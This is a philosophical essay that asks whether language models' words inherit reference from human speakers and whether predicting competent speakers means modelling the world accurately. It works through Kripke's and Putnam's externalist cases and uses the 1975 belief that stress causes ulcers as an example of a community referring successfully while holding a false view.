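# Reference-fixing and truth-tracking in deference-based arguments about language model belief

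## Reference, truth and reliance on other speakers

Large language models learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, much of it written by people. Philosophers disagree over whether the sentences these models produce are about anything. One family of answers appeals to other speakers. Many people who use the word "elm" could not pick an elm out of a row of trees, but their word still refers to elms because they learned it in a community where it already did. A language model learned the word from that community's writing, so perhaps its word refers to elms too. Deference-based arguments about language model belief start from this idea and argue further that a system that models competent speakers thereby models the world those speakers talk about, and so has something like beliefs about that world.

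The larger conclusion does not follow from the opening thought alone. A word can refer to a thing even when much of what its users say about that thing is false, and a newcomer who picks up the word may pick up the falsehoods too. Philosophers of language drew the distinctions that explain this long before language models existed, mostly by considering people who know very little about what they are discussing.

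### Reference, truth condition and truth value

In *Naming and Necessity*, which grew out of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, Saul Kripke uses the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs" as an example. Reference is the relation between a word or representation and the thing or kind it is about, in this case between the name "Aristotle" and a certain Greek philosopher. The claim's truth condition is what the world would have to be like for the claim to be true, which here means that the philosopher was fond of dogs. Its truth value is whether it is true or false. Anyone who understands the sentence can identify the referent and the truth condition, but quite possibly no living person knows the truth value.

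If a speaker uses "Aristotle" to mean Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate, rather than the philosopher, the truth condition changes, because the claim is now about Onassis's feelings about dogs. If the speaker means the philosopher and he had in fact detested dogs, the name would still have referred to him and the truth condition would have been the same, but the claim would have been false. Reference and truth condition together determine which fact matters, but not whether the claim is true.

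Names are the standard example of things that refer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) also includes concepts, mental maps and pictures, so reference may well extend to states inside a machine. For a general word like "rabbit", philosophers usually talk about its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Like names, general words can be used to make false claims about the things they pick out. For example, "Rabbits eat only carrots" is a false claim about rabbits.

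False claims need reference as much as true ones do. If "Aristotle" named nobody, there would be no man for a speaker to be wrong about. This is easy to overlook because successful reference sounds like an achievement, and people tend to credit the speaker with knowledge because of it.

### Three speakers who know too little

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of names was the description theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this theory, a speaker associates a name with a description, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits it. This explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be a discovery even though both names refer to Venus, because people had associated a different description with each name. The theory also implies that a speaker's main beliefs about the bearer of a name can hardly be false, since the bearer is by definition whatever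 those beliefs are true of.

Kripke's best-known counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. The only thing many people have heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms can yield all the truths of arithmetic). Kripke asks his audience to imagine that a man called Schmidt really did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt is then the one person who fits the description. On the description theory, everyone who says "Gödel proved incompleteness" has been talking about Schmidt, and has been right. Kripke thinks this is plainly wrong, and that they have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

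The story is fiction, but Kripke also gave real examples. Most people "know" Giuseppe Peano as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that later readers ignored. He had also often heard people say that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. Nobody concludes that "Peano" refers to Dedekind, or that "Einstein" refers to whoever did most to build the bomb.

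A description theorist can try a safer description. Perhaps "Gödel" refers to the man *whom most people credit* with the proof, who is still Gödel even if Schmidt did the work. Kripke first replies that opinion may have changed without the speaker noticing. If most people now credit Dedekind with the axioms once credited to Peano, a speaker with the outdated view still has "a false belief about Peano, not a true belief about Dedekind". His more fundamental reply is that people can credit Gödel with the proof only if their word "Gödel" already refers to him. If each person uses the name for whomever the others credit, the procedure is circular and nobody has named anyone. What competent speakers of a time and place generally believe therefore cannot be what first gives the name its bearer, and the name must be connected to the man in some way that does not depend on opinions about him.

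Kripke himself suggests that what a name refers to depends on the history of its use. Parents name a baby, they talk about the child to friends, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of the chain who has overheard talk of "Feynman" in the market still refers to Richard Feynman, even if he could not tell him from his fellow physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The speaker does not have to remember the actual chain or even be right about it. Kripke imagines a man who got the name "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but who later misremembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The man still refers to the orator. Kripke offers this as a better picture rather than a finished theory, and he points out that some chains fail. A child's use of "Santa Claus" may trace back to a historical saint, but the child is probably not talking about the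 saint.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of each was the same, that of a common deciduous tree. Yet "elm" as he used it was true of elms and "beech" was true of beeches. Nothing in his head could account for the difference. He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where people have switched the two words and where a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him lives. The duplicate has the same thoughts in the same words, but when he says "elm" he means beeches. Putnam's explanation is a division of linguistic labour. Many people have reason to wear, buy or discuss gold, but only a few need a reliable way of telling it from imitations. Everyone else can rely on those few, so the community as a whole has the means of recognising gold even though many of its members do not.

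Unlike the elm example, Putnam's Twin Earth story about water has no experts who know the difference. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a quite different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that the Earth word "water" was true only of H2O even then. Speakers had in effect pointed at samples and applied the word to whatever was the same liquid, though finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of investigation. An English speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that no contemporary could have corrected. A whole community, and not just an individual, can therefore be wrong about what falls under a word without changing what the word refers to.

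The third case is about beliefs rather than words. Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that stiffening joints are a symptom and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

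Burge then keeps everything about the patient fixed, including his physical history, his sensations and the words he hears and speaks, and changes only how the people around him use "arthritis". In the imagined community, doctors and dictionary-makers also apply the word to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the patient's thigh. The word does not mean arthritis there, and Burge concludes that the imagined patient has no beliefs about arthritis and that his thoughts are about a broader condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains that the actual patient's belief about his thigh is false and the imagined patient's is true, although the two men are physically alike and would express their beliefs in the same words.

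Philosophers generally draw from such cases the view called externalism, which holds that what a person's words or thoughts are about depends partly on history and surroundings outside that person. Gödel's admirer and Burge's patient are mistaken, while Putnam in front of a beech is merely ignorant until he calls it an elm. In every case, the verdict that the speaker has gone wrong depends on the word having kept its ordinary reference. If reference had followed the speaker's beliefs instead, "Gödel" would name whoever proved the theorem, and the claim that Gödel proved it would be trivial. "Arthritis" in the patient's mouth would cover whatever he was disposed to apply it to, including the condition in his thigh, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. The link between word and thing must be at least partly independent of what the speaker believes, or the speaker could not believe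 anything false about the thing.

Michael Devitt's *Reference* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes historical theories of this kind as removing an epistemic burden from speakers, who can designate Cicero despite ignorance and Einstein despite error. This is what makes the theories plausible for ordinary people. But if a speaker can refer to Einstein without knowing much about him, then referring to him is very weak evidence of knowing much about him. Whatever the speaker does know must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the same conversations that supplied the name.

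Some philosophers dispute these cases. Tim Crane argued in 1991 that Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept in both, the broader one. On that reading, he never had the belief that Burge ascribes to him. The patient's behaviour seems to count against this, since he takes the doctor to have contradicted him and backs down. A defender of Crane can answer that the patient learned a fact about the word. Other critics, especially experimental philosophers, distrust the method of consulting intuitions about imaginary planets and suspect that the intuitions vary between cultures. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, finds no consensus and cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists. An argument that extends human reference to a language model is open to the same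 dispute from its first step. Someone who agrees with Crane about the patient has little reason to suppose that a model's "arthritis" means what doctors mean by it merely because the model learned the word from their writing.

### Semantic and epistemic deference

The patient relies on other people both when he uses a word whose meaning he did not settle and when he accepts a medical opinion he cannot check. Philosophers often call both of these deference, and the shared name has caused trouble. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch separate them by what the person who defers is committed to. In epistemic deference the commitment is roughly "I will assign high credence to what the experts tell me about T", where credence means degree of confidence. In semantic deference it is roughly "I want to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use 'T'". The first commitment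 is about T itself, such as a disease, a tree or a metal, while the second is about the word "T".

A speaker can defer to experts semantically, about what a word means, without deferring to them epistemically, about what is true, and vice versa. Cappelen and Deutsch mention a speaker who sees experts as cogs in a machinery of repression and refuses to defer to them. Suppose she has arthritis and wants to argue in public that doctors are wrong about its causes. She gives their opinions no weight, but she wants her word "arthritis" to refer to the disease they use it for, since otherwise she would not be disagreeing with them. She defers semantically but not epistemically. Now suppose she travels to China and, through an interpreter, asks a specialist about her joints. He speaks only Mandarin and has never heard the English word, but he impresses her so much that she believes everything he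 says. She defers to him epistemically but not semantically, because he has no use of "arthritis" for her to follow. Cappelen and Deutsch use Mandarin-speaking experts to make much the same point. Such experts deserve belief about the disease, but it is hard to see how they could influence the meaning of an English word.

The two are hard to separate in practice. When Burge's doctor says that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he is stating a medical fact, but, as Burge notes, the patient could have found the same thing in any dictionary. By accepting it, the patient improves both his understanding of the disease and his command of the word. Putnam's remark that an ordinary speaker can rely on a special subclass of speakers to recognise gold can also be read either way. Cappelen and Deutsch read it in the epistemic sense, as being about how someone might find out whether a ring is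 gold, and they observe that the word "deference" appears in neither Putnam's essay nor Burge's. They also deny that sharing a word's reference requires deference of any kind, which is a minority view. The distinction is useful whether or not they are right about that.

When semantic deference succeeds, it gives a speaker's claims the same subject matter as the experts' claims, and hence the same truth conditions, but it doesn't affect which claims the speaker accepts. Epistemic deference does, but it brings the speaker closer to the truth only where the experts are close to it themselves. For example, the student who credited Peano with the axioms believed what better-informed people had told him. His use of the name referred to Peano and his trust in his teachers was reasonable, but his belief was false if Kripke's informants had the history right.

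### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network's predictions are wrong. Post-training then adapts the resulting base model, partly by further training on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards may follow human preferences or depend on a check of the answer, as with mathematics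 and computer code. When the finished model processes a text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each layer and each token position. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives "activation vector" as one of several names for it. Each component of a layer adds its output to this vector and passes the sum on, and *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) therefore describes the vector as a "running summary" of the text up to that point. Researchers examine these activations to learn what a model represents, rather than what it writes.

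It is not obvious that this process involves deference. Cappelen and Deutsch define both kinds of deference by what a person wants or is prepared to believe, but pre-training requires only predictions, not wants or credences. Those predictions are scored against the text. If the next word in a sentence about who discovered the axioms is "Peano", the training procedure rewards a high probability for "Peano", whether or not he discovered them.

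## The argument from modelling speakers to modelling the world

A model that does well by this measure has learned a great deal about how people write about Peano, and about elms, gold and arthritis. It is a further question whether it has thereby learned about the man, the trees, the metal and the disease. The argument that it has runs in five steps:

1. A model that predicts competent speakers well represents how they use their words.
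2. Its representations inherit the referents of those words.
3. So its representations are about the world.
4. A system whose representations are about the world, and match what competent speakers say, represents how the world is.
5. So modelling competent speakers amounts to modelling the world.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and steps 3 and 5 are conclusions. Here, a competent speaker is anyone who can use a word in the ordinary way, as Putnam could use "elm". Step 1 is the least contentious premise, because a system could hardly predict where "elm" appears in English without learning, in some form, that people use it for a kind of tree.

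The idea of inheritance enters at step 2. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend something close to it with the example of Luke, a logic student. The only thing Luke has read about Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because the proof was Gödel's. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference, as Kripke would, by the history of Luke's word. If a language model learned from the same text and produced the same sentence, its word "Peano" may refer to Peano as Luke's does.

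Mandelkern and Linzen offer this tentatively, without claiming a decisive argument, and leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes that a model's words inherit reference this way, because it argues that a speaker must intend to defer. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, tie reference to internal states that training has selected for carrying useful information. Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss only the words a model outputs. Step 2 is about the model's representations, which may include internal activations, so it goes somewhat further than they do.

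Mandelkern and Linzen do not assert step 4, and their own example counts against it. Luke's belief is about Peano and matches what his source wrote, but it misrepresents who proved the theorem. They even allow that a model might be totally incompetent about the facts of a domain and still refer to the things in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, also says they argue only that models may inherit reference.

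### What "models the world" can mean

The argument sounds better than it is partly because "models the world" can mean several things. The weakest is that the model is about the world. A map of Lisbon that puts a street in the wrong place is still a map of Lisbon, and the street's placement is a mistake because the map represents Lisbon. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, draws on work about scientific models to separate this kind of inaccuracy from misuse. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels is misusing it, and their wrong turns do not show that the map is inaccurate.

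In a stronger sense, the model captures the truth conditions of claims. The sentences "Stress causes ulcers" and "Ulcers cause stress" contain the same words with the same referents, but they are true under different conditions. A system captures the difference if, for instance, it treats a study of people with stressful jobs as bearing on the first claim and a study of how patients feel after their diagnosis as bearing on the second. Inheriting the referents of "stress" and "ulcers" does not guarantee this. Predicting speakers well probably requires capturing some of these differences, but that depends on what the model has learned about the structure of sentences and inferences, and needs separate evidence.

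Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use "represent the world" in roughly this sense. They ask whether a model's activations have truth conditions and argue that they do. They rely mostly on experiments that test what those activations encode, and partly on the causal chain that runs from cats to text about cats to a model's activations. Their definition allows false representations, so a model could satisfy it and be wrong about a great deal.

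In the strongest sense, modelling the world means tracking which claims are true, so that the model's representations would differ if the facts differed. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses an example to distinguish this from having truth conditions. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a laboratory with calibrated instruments, or from a text-only model that produces it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The truth condition is the same in both cases. But if the sample had contained twice as much lead, the laboratory would have reported a different number and the model would have written the same one, so if the model's sentence is true, it is true only by luck.

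Steps 1 to 3 support only the claim about subject matter. In step 4, representing "how the world is" can mean representing the world as being a certain way, whether or not it is that way, or representing it as it actually is. Step 4 is plausible in the first sense, and step 5 then claims little. But anyone who wants to rely on what a model represents needs the second sense, and steps 1 to 3 don't show that the model represents the world accurately.

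### Stomach ulcers in 1975

The medical profession referred successfully to peptic ulcers while being wrong about their main cause. A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered a bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in patients' stomachs. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), the accepted view at the time was that stress and lifestyle were the major causes of ulcers. It is now well established that the bacterium causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of stomach ulcers.

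Warren had noticed small curved bacteria in about half of the patients whose biopsies he examined, always close to signs of inflammation. He and Marshall then studied biopsies from 100 patients and found the organism in almost all of those with gastric inflammation or an ulcer. Studies of volunteers, trials of antibiotics and epidemiological work established the link. People had also had a reason not to look for an infection. They believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there, as the Australian Academy of Science's *2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* recounts.

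Acid did play a part in ulcers. Doctors could heal an ulcer by reducing acid production, but it often came back because the bacteria and inflammation remained. On the current view, infection in the lower stomach leads the upper part to produce more acid, which makes an ulcer in the duodenum more likely. Those who blamed excess acid had therefore mistaken an intermediate cause for the original one.

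Suppose a doctor in 1975 tells a patient that stress is the main cause of ulcers, and the patient repeats it. This was probably already the accepted view, as it was in 1982, since nobody had yet identified the bacterium. The doctor has seen ulcers and can diagnose them. The patient has only a vague idea of what an ulcer is, but defers to doctors about what the word means. Both refer to ulcers, and both make the same false claim about them. Like Burge's doctor, Marshall and Warren could correct the mistake only because "ulcer" still referred to the same disease.

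Suppose next that someone trained a language model on everything doctors and patients had written by 1975, and that it predicted their writing perfectly. Asked for the main cause of ulcers, it would give a high probability to "stress". Asked whether bacteria might be responsible, it would probably answer that they cannot live in stomach acid. Suppose also that the argument is right up to step 3, so the model's "ulcer" refers to ulcers. The model might even capture the truth condition of the claim about stress and be able to describe what evidence would count against it. The claim would still be false, and the model would be wrong in the same way as the people it models. A model that gave a higher probability to "an infection" would be closer to the truth but worse at predicting the text.

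The model would not be tracking the truth about the cause either. If stress had been the main cause, the doctors of 1975 would probably have written much the same pages about it, and a model of those pages would have been much the same. The model would track the truth about bleeding, though, because doctors could see for themselves that ulcers can bleed. If ulcers never bled, the textbooks would have been different, and so would the model. A model of speakers can therefore track the truth about some features of a disease but not others, even though its word for the disease refers to the same thing throughout.

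### Claims that prediction requires understanding the world

Some AI researchers have said things that sound like step 5. In a March 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He described that reality as people, with their thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things, and said that a model could deduce all of these from the text. A doctor's belief about stress is part of what led to the text of 1975. The bacterium is too, less directly, since it gave patients the ulcers that doctors wrote about, but a system could predict most of what they wrote without representing the bacterium.

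*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the statement "Predicting tokens requires understanding the world". Its main example is a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. To predict the answer, a model has to predict the professor's silent thoughts, including what the professor knows about physics and how it applies to the question. A model that could do this for an answer the professor had never given before would be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is a good argument about reasoning ability, but it leads to the truth about physics only because the example is about what the professor *knows*, and people can know only what is true. If the expert is a stomach specialist in 1975, the model has to predict what the specialist believes, and the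 better it does so, the more confidently it will wrongly attribute ulcers to stress. The page also notes that developers now train models to complete tasks as well as to predict text, so its view of current systems doesn't rest only on prediction.

Sutskever and the website both base something like step 5 on the difficulty of prediction. Neither uses steps 2 and 3 or appeals to reference or deference.

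Other researchers accept much of this picture but deny that the model learns the world itself. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, propose that each person builds an internal model of the world through perception and action, that a society encodes these models in its shared language, and that a language model decodes the language to recover an approximation of the collective result. They call this a collective world model, and say that the language model does not model the world directly and that its seemingly objective knowledge is "pseudo-objective". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes the same distinction in the title of an appendix, "LLMs Mimic the Human World Model, Not the World Itself". Ruyant goes further, holding that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, as its makers define "appropriate". One of his reasons is that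 the makers trained it on texts, whereas someone who wanted a model of molecules would train one on data about molecules. He adds that the words in those texts can still be meaningful, so he can reject step 5 without settling the dispute over step 2.

In some domains modelling the text does amount to modelling the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A simple classifier could identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, and when the researchers altered those activations, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. But, as Reynolds points out, the moves in Othello completely determine the position. The cause of ulcers could not be deduced in this way from what doctors wrote in 1975, though perhaps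 a very capable reader of their case reports could have guessed at an infection from the relapses. Goldstein and Levinstein think a model could in principle form such hypotheses about whatever lies behind its text. A model that did so for ulcers would have made a discovery from evidence and departed from what competent speakers said, which is the opposite of what step 4 relies on.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set reference aside and take seriously the hypothesis that models track truth, since tracking truth might help them predict text. None of these authors defends all five steps. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models' words can refer without claiming that what models say is accurate, and those who come closest to claiming that models understand the world do not argue for this from reference.

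### A premise about speakers

The most promising repair is to add the premise that competent speakers are mostly right about the subject. If they are, and if a system's representations match what they say, then those representations are mostly right too. This reasoning is largely unobjectionable, and the added premise is surely true for many subjects. For example, people who mention where Paris is generally say that it is in France.

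The premise is an empirical claim about a group of people. It may be true of their opinions about geography and false of their opinions about diet, or true of doctors in one century and false of doctors in another. To find out, someone has to compare what the group says with the facts, which means investigating the facts. The theory of reference cannot replace that investigation, because Kripke and Putnam designed their cases to show that words keep their referents when speakers are wrong. (Donald Davidson held that nobody could interpret speakers at all without taking most of their beliefs to be true, but even this would leave room for a mistake about one disease.)

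Reference contributes little here. Suppose one model is trained on medical writing up to 1975 and another on medical writing up to 2005, the year Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize. "Ulcer" refers to the same disease in both bodies of text, and steps 1 to 3 apply equally to both models, but the first will name stress as the main cause and the second will name a bacterium. The difference comes from thirty years of medicine, including the biopsies, the antibiotic trials and the rewriting of the textbooks.

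Even where speakers are mostly right, that may not be enough. The doctors of 1975 were presumably right about most things to do with ulcers, such as where they occur, how they feel, and that they can bleed or perforate. But their claim about the cause was false, and whether patients were cured depended on it. A model of speakers who are mostly right will also be mostly right, but this does not show which of its claims are wrong.

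The repair also doesn't explain why speakers are right, which matters if the aim is truth-tracking rather than a high score. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) observes that text-only models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. Reynolds accordingly requires more than descent from human text: what people write must have been corrected against the facts, and the effects of those corrections must survive in the trained model. A large body of propaganda can influence a model as strongly as a scientific literature does. Propagandists may refer to real people and events throughout, but they revise their text according to what persuades an audience or suits the party. A better version of the added premise would therefore be that speakers' opinions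 on the subject have responded to evidence about it, which again has to be established one subject at a time.

Researchers can most easily confirm that speakers are right on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Herrmann and Levinstein face this problem when they consider how to test the accuracy of a model's beliefs. The test needs settled, unambiguous facts, which rules out string theory, much of economics and even whether most people benefit from multivitamins, although a model's view on these questions would be worth having. Settled opinion can also be wrong. A researcher who wrote such a test in 1975 might well have marked the statement that stress is the main cause of ulcers as true and credited the model for agreeing.

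## How a model's words could inherit their reference

Step 2 of the argument holds that a model's representations inherit the referents of the words it learned from. The usual objection is that a text-only model receives only strings of symbols. It has had no contact with apples and could not sort them from oranges, and no arrangement of symbols determines by itself what the symbols stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen, who wrote their paper to answer this objection, accept that form alone does not fix reference but reply that training text is more than form. People wrote it using words that already had referents, and the history that connects those words to things belongs to the text whether or not the model has access to it.

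### Luke, the ants and Izzy

The case of Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano, and a false one, shows how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone by name. The description he would give of Peano fits Gödel, and he could not tell the two men apart. He might infer that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but even this could be false without changing whom Luke's text message is about. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that both logicians went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes. Luke's use of the name traces back to Peano, even though he assumes it traces back to whoever proved incompleteness.

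Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself, but the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen do not settle whether a model belongs to such a community. Chatbots converse in ordinary ways, which counts in favour of membership. They can also learn the inferences that members make, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", because these are connections between words. But membership may also require an intention to use words as the community does, which a model might lack. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be minimal, since a small child can refer to things without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model can have even a minimal intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

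Their last case is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that he has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is a good objection to the idea that isolation from the world prevents reference. It is weaker support for the claim that language models refer, because Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, and whether a model has anything comparable is part of what is in dispute.

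Inheriting reference does not require true beliefs about the referent, so even a model that was wholly incompetent about a subject could refer to the things in it.

### Whether a word's history is enough

Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally settle what the word refers to. He starts from the idea that a good explanation cites a difference. If John has paresis, a brain disease, and José and Maryan do not, and only John had untreated syphilis, then the syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop it. Similarly, the history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because only H2O figures in that history. But the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Wherever speakers met H2O they also met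 oxygen, so any causal chain from the word to one also leads to the other.

Ostertag points out that chemists' use of "water" varies, which is a problem for the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to them. Chemists apply the word to pure samples of H2O and not to pure samples of oxygen. But a chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath will be happy with the ordinary kind, while one who makes the same request in an isotope-sensitive experiment means something more exact. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right subset of chemists' uses, and it is hard to explain how they do this without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was supposed to replace.

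This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that history alone fixes a word's referent, but it has less force against inheritance. Whatever made "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen did so long before anyone built a language model, and a borrower does not have to do it again. But Ostertag stresses that for Kripke each link in the chain is a speaker's intention to preserve reference, so a borrower must have that intention. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if deference is inessential, but he doubts that either condition holds.

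Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions, most clearly proper names, but deny that it generalises. The history of "Peano" leads back to Peano himself, but the history of "democracy" or "love" doesn't lead back to any such object, and "here" in a model's output has no place to pick out. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of language users. They say that, strictly speaking, only people refer, by using words. On their view, readers feel that Luke's message is about Peano because their own thoughts are about Peano. The ants' trail gives a reader exactly the same data as Luke's message, but the reader suspects that Luke meant something.

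An externalist can answer that the suspicion might be mistaken. A reader who mistook the ants' trail for a message would have all the same thoughts about Peano, even though nobody had said anything false about him. Baggio and Murphy can reply that Luke meant something and the ants did not. That would explain the difference by the speaker's intention, and they think models cannot form intentions.

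Baggio and Murphy also give a good reason to hope that a model's names refer. If "Peano" referred to nobody in a model's biography of him, they observe, checking the biography for errors would amount to comparing readers' interpretations. However, their own account of communication does not require accuracy. They think people understand one another because their individual languages overlap sufficiently. Doctors' and patients' languages presumably overlapped very well when they talked about ulcers in 1975, even though the prevailing view of what caused ulcers was wrong.

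### Whether training can replace an intention

Kripke requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that language models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions, and asks whether their words could inherit reference in some other way. His human example is Martha, who has lived in isolation and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she repeats this, or asks whether Obama is still alive, she is talking about him, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

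Koch distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, and he thinks a name keeps its reference as long as the speaker does not decide to use it differently. When a speaker first picks up a name, though, something has to secure continuity with earlier use. For people this is an intention. For a model, Koch argues, it is the training, since developers build models to apply words as the training texts do, and a model without intentions cannot decide to give a name to something else, such as an aardvark. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude borrowers who deviate, so a system that cannot deviate does not need it. Koch extends the argument from names to terms for natural and social kinds, such as "gold", "pneumococcus" and "money", and "ulcer" would presumably qualify.

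Koch also applies the argument to a rival theory from Gareth Evans, which says that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Evans wanted to explain how confusion can change what a name refers to. "Madagascar", for example, came to refer to the island after Marco Polo misunderstood what local people meant by it. Koch suggests that in a model, the associated information would be statistical data about the words that surround a name, and its source would be whatever the writers of the text got their own information from.

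In Evans's theory, information helps determine what a name refers to. Most of that information must come from the right thing, but it need not be accurate. A mistake can threaten reference if it attaches information about one thing to the name of another, as it would if everything people said about "Peano" had really come from Gödel's life. The mistake about ulcers was different, because doctors got their information from patients with ulcers and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

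In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green disputes Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. He objects that models represent linguistic units by their statistical distribution, which people do not appear to do. He also points to a difference in performance. Somebody in the training text may have pointed out a red beach ball or apologised, and Koch does not claim that a text-only model can do such things. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what developers build models to do, whatever the mechanism, and that a person who could not apologise or give warnings could still use names. Koch seems to be right on this point, since Kripke's speaker in the market can use Feynman's name without being able to recognise him.

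Green prefers to start from what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is, roughly, uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it consists of a noun and a verb, but without knowing that it means "the dog barks". The words would still have their usual meaning, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words also carry their usual meaning and reference. This account has the advantage of covering words like "and" and "must", which nobody ever attached to an object.

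Koch replies first that Austin required the speaker to utter the words *as* belonging to a language, which takes an intention. A cough that happens to sound like "go" is not the word "go". His second reply is that grammar seems the wrong sort of thing to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody has that name, he has not referred to that person. Green could answer that a made-up sound does not belong to the vocabulary Koch was using. But then the name's place in an established language determines its referent, and the speaker's grammar only helps to make the utterance a use of that language.

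Green's condition requires even less belief than Koch's. Someone who says "Mbwa anabweka" in this way need not have any beliefs about dogs, or even know that the sentence is about dogs.

### What an intention would add

The most thorough case against inherited reference is *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her hearers naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal and her intention determines which meaning "bat" has, even against the most natural interpretation. They extend the point from ambiguous words to whole languages. "There is something in the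 boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages. They argue that only the speaker's attitudes tie it to one of them.

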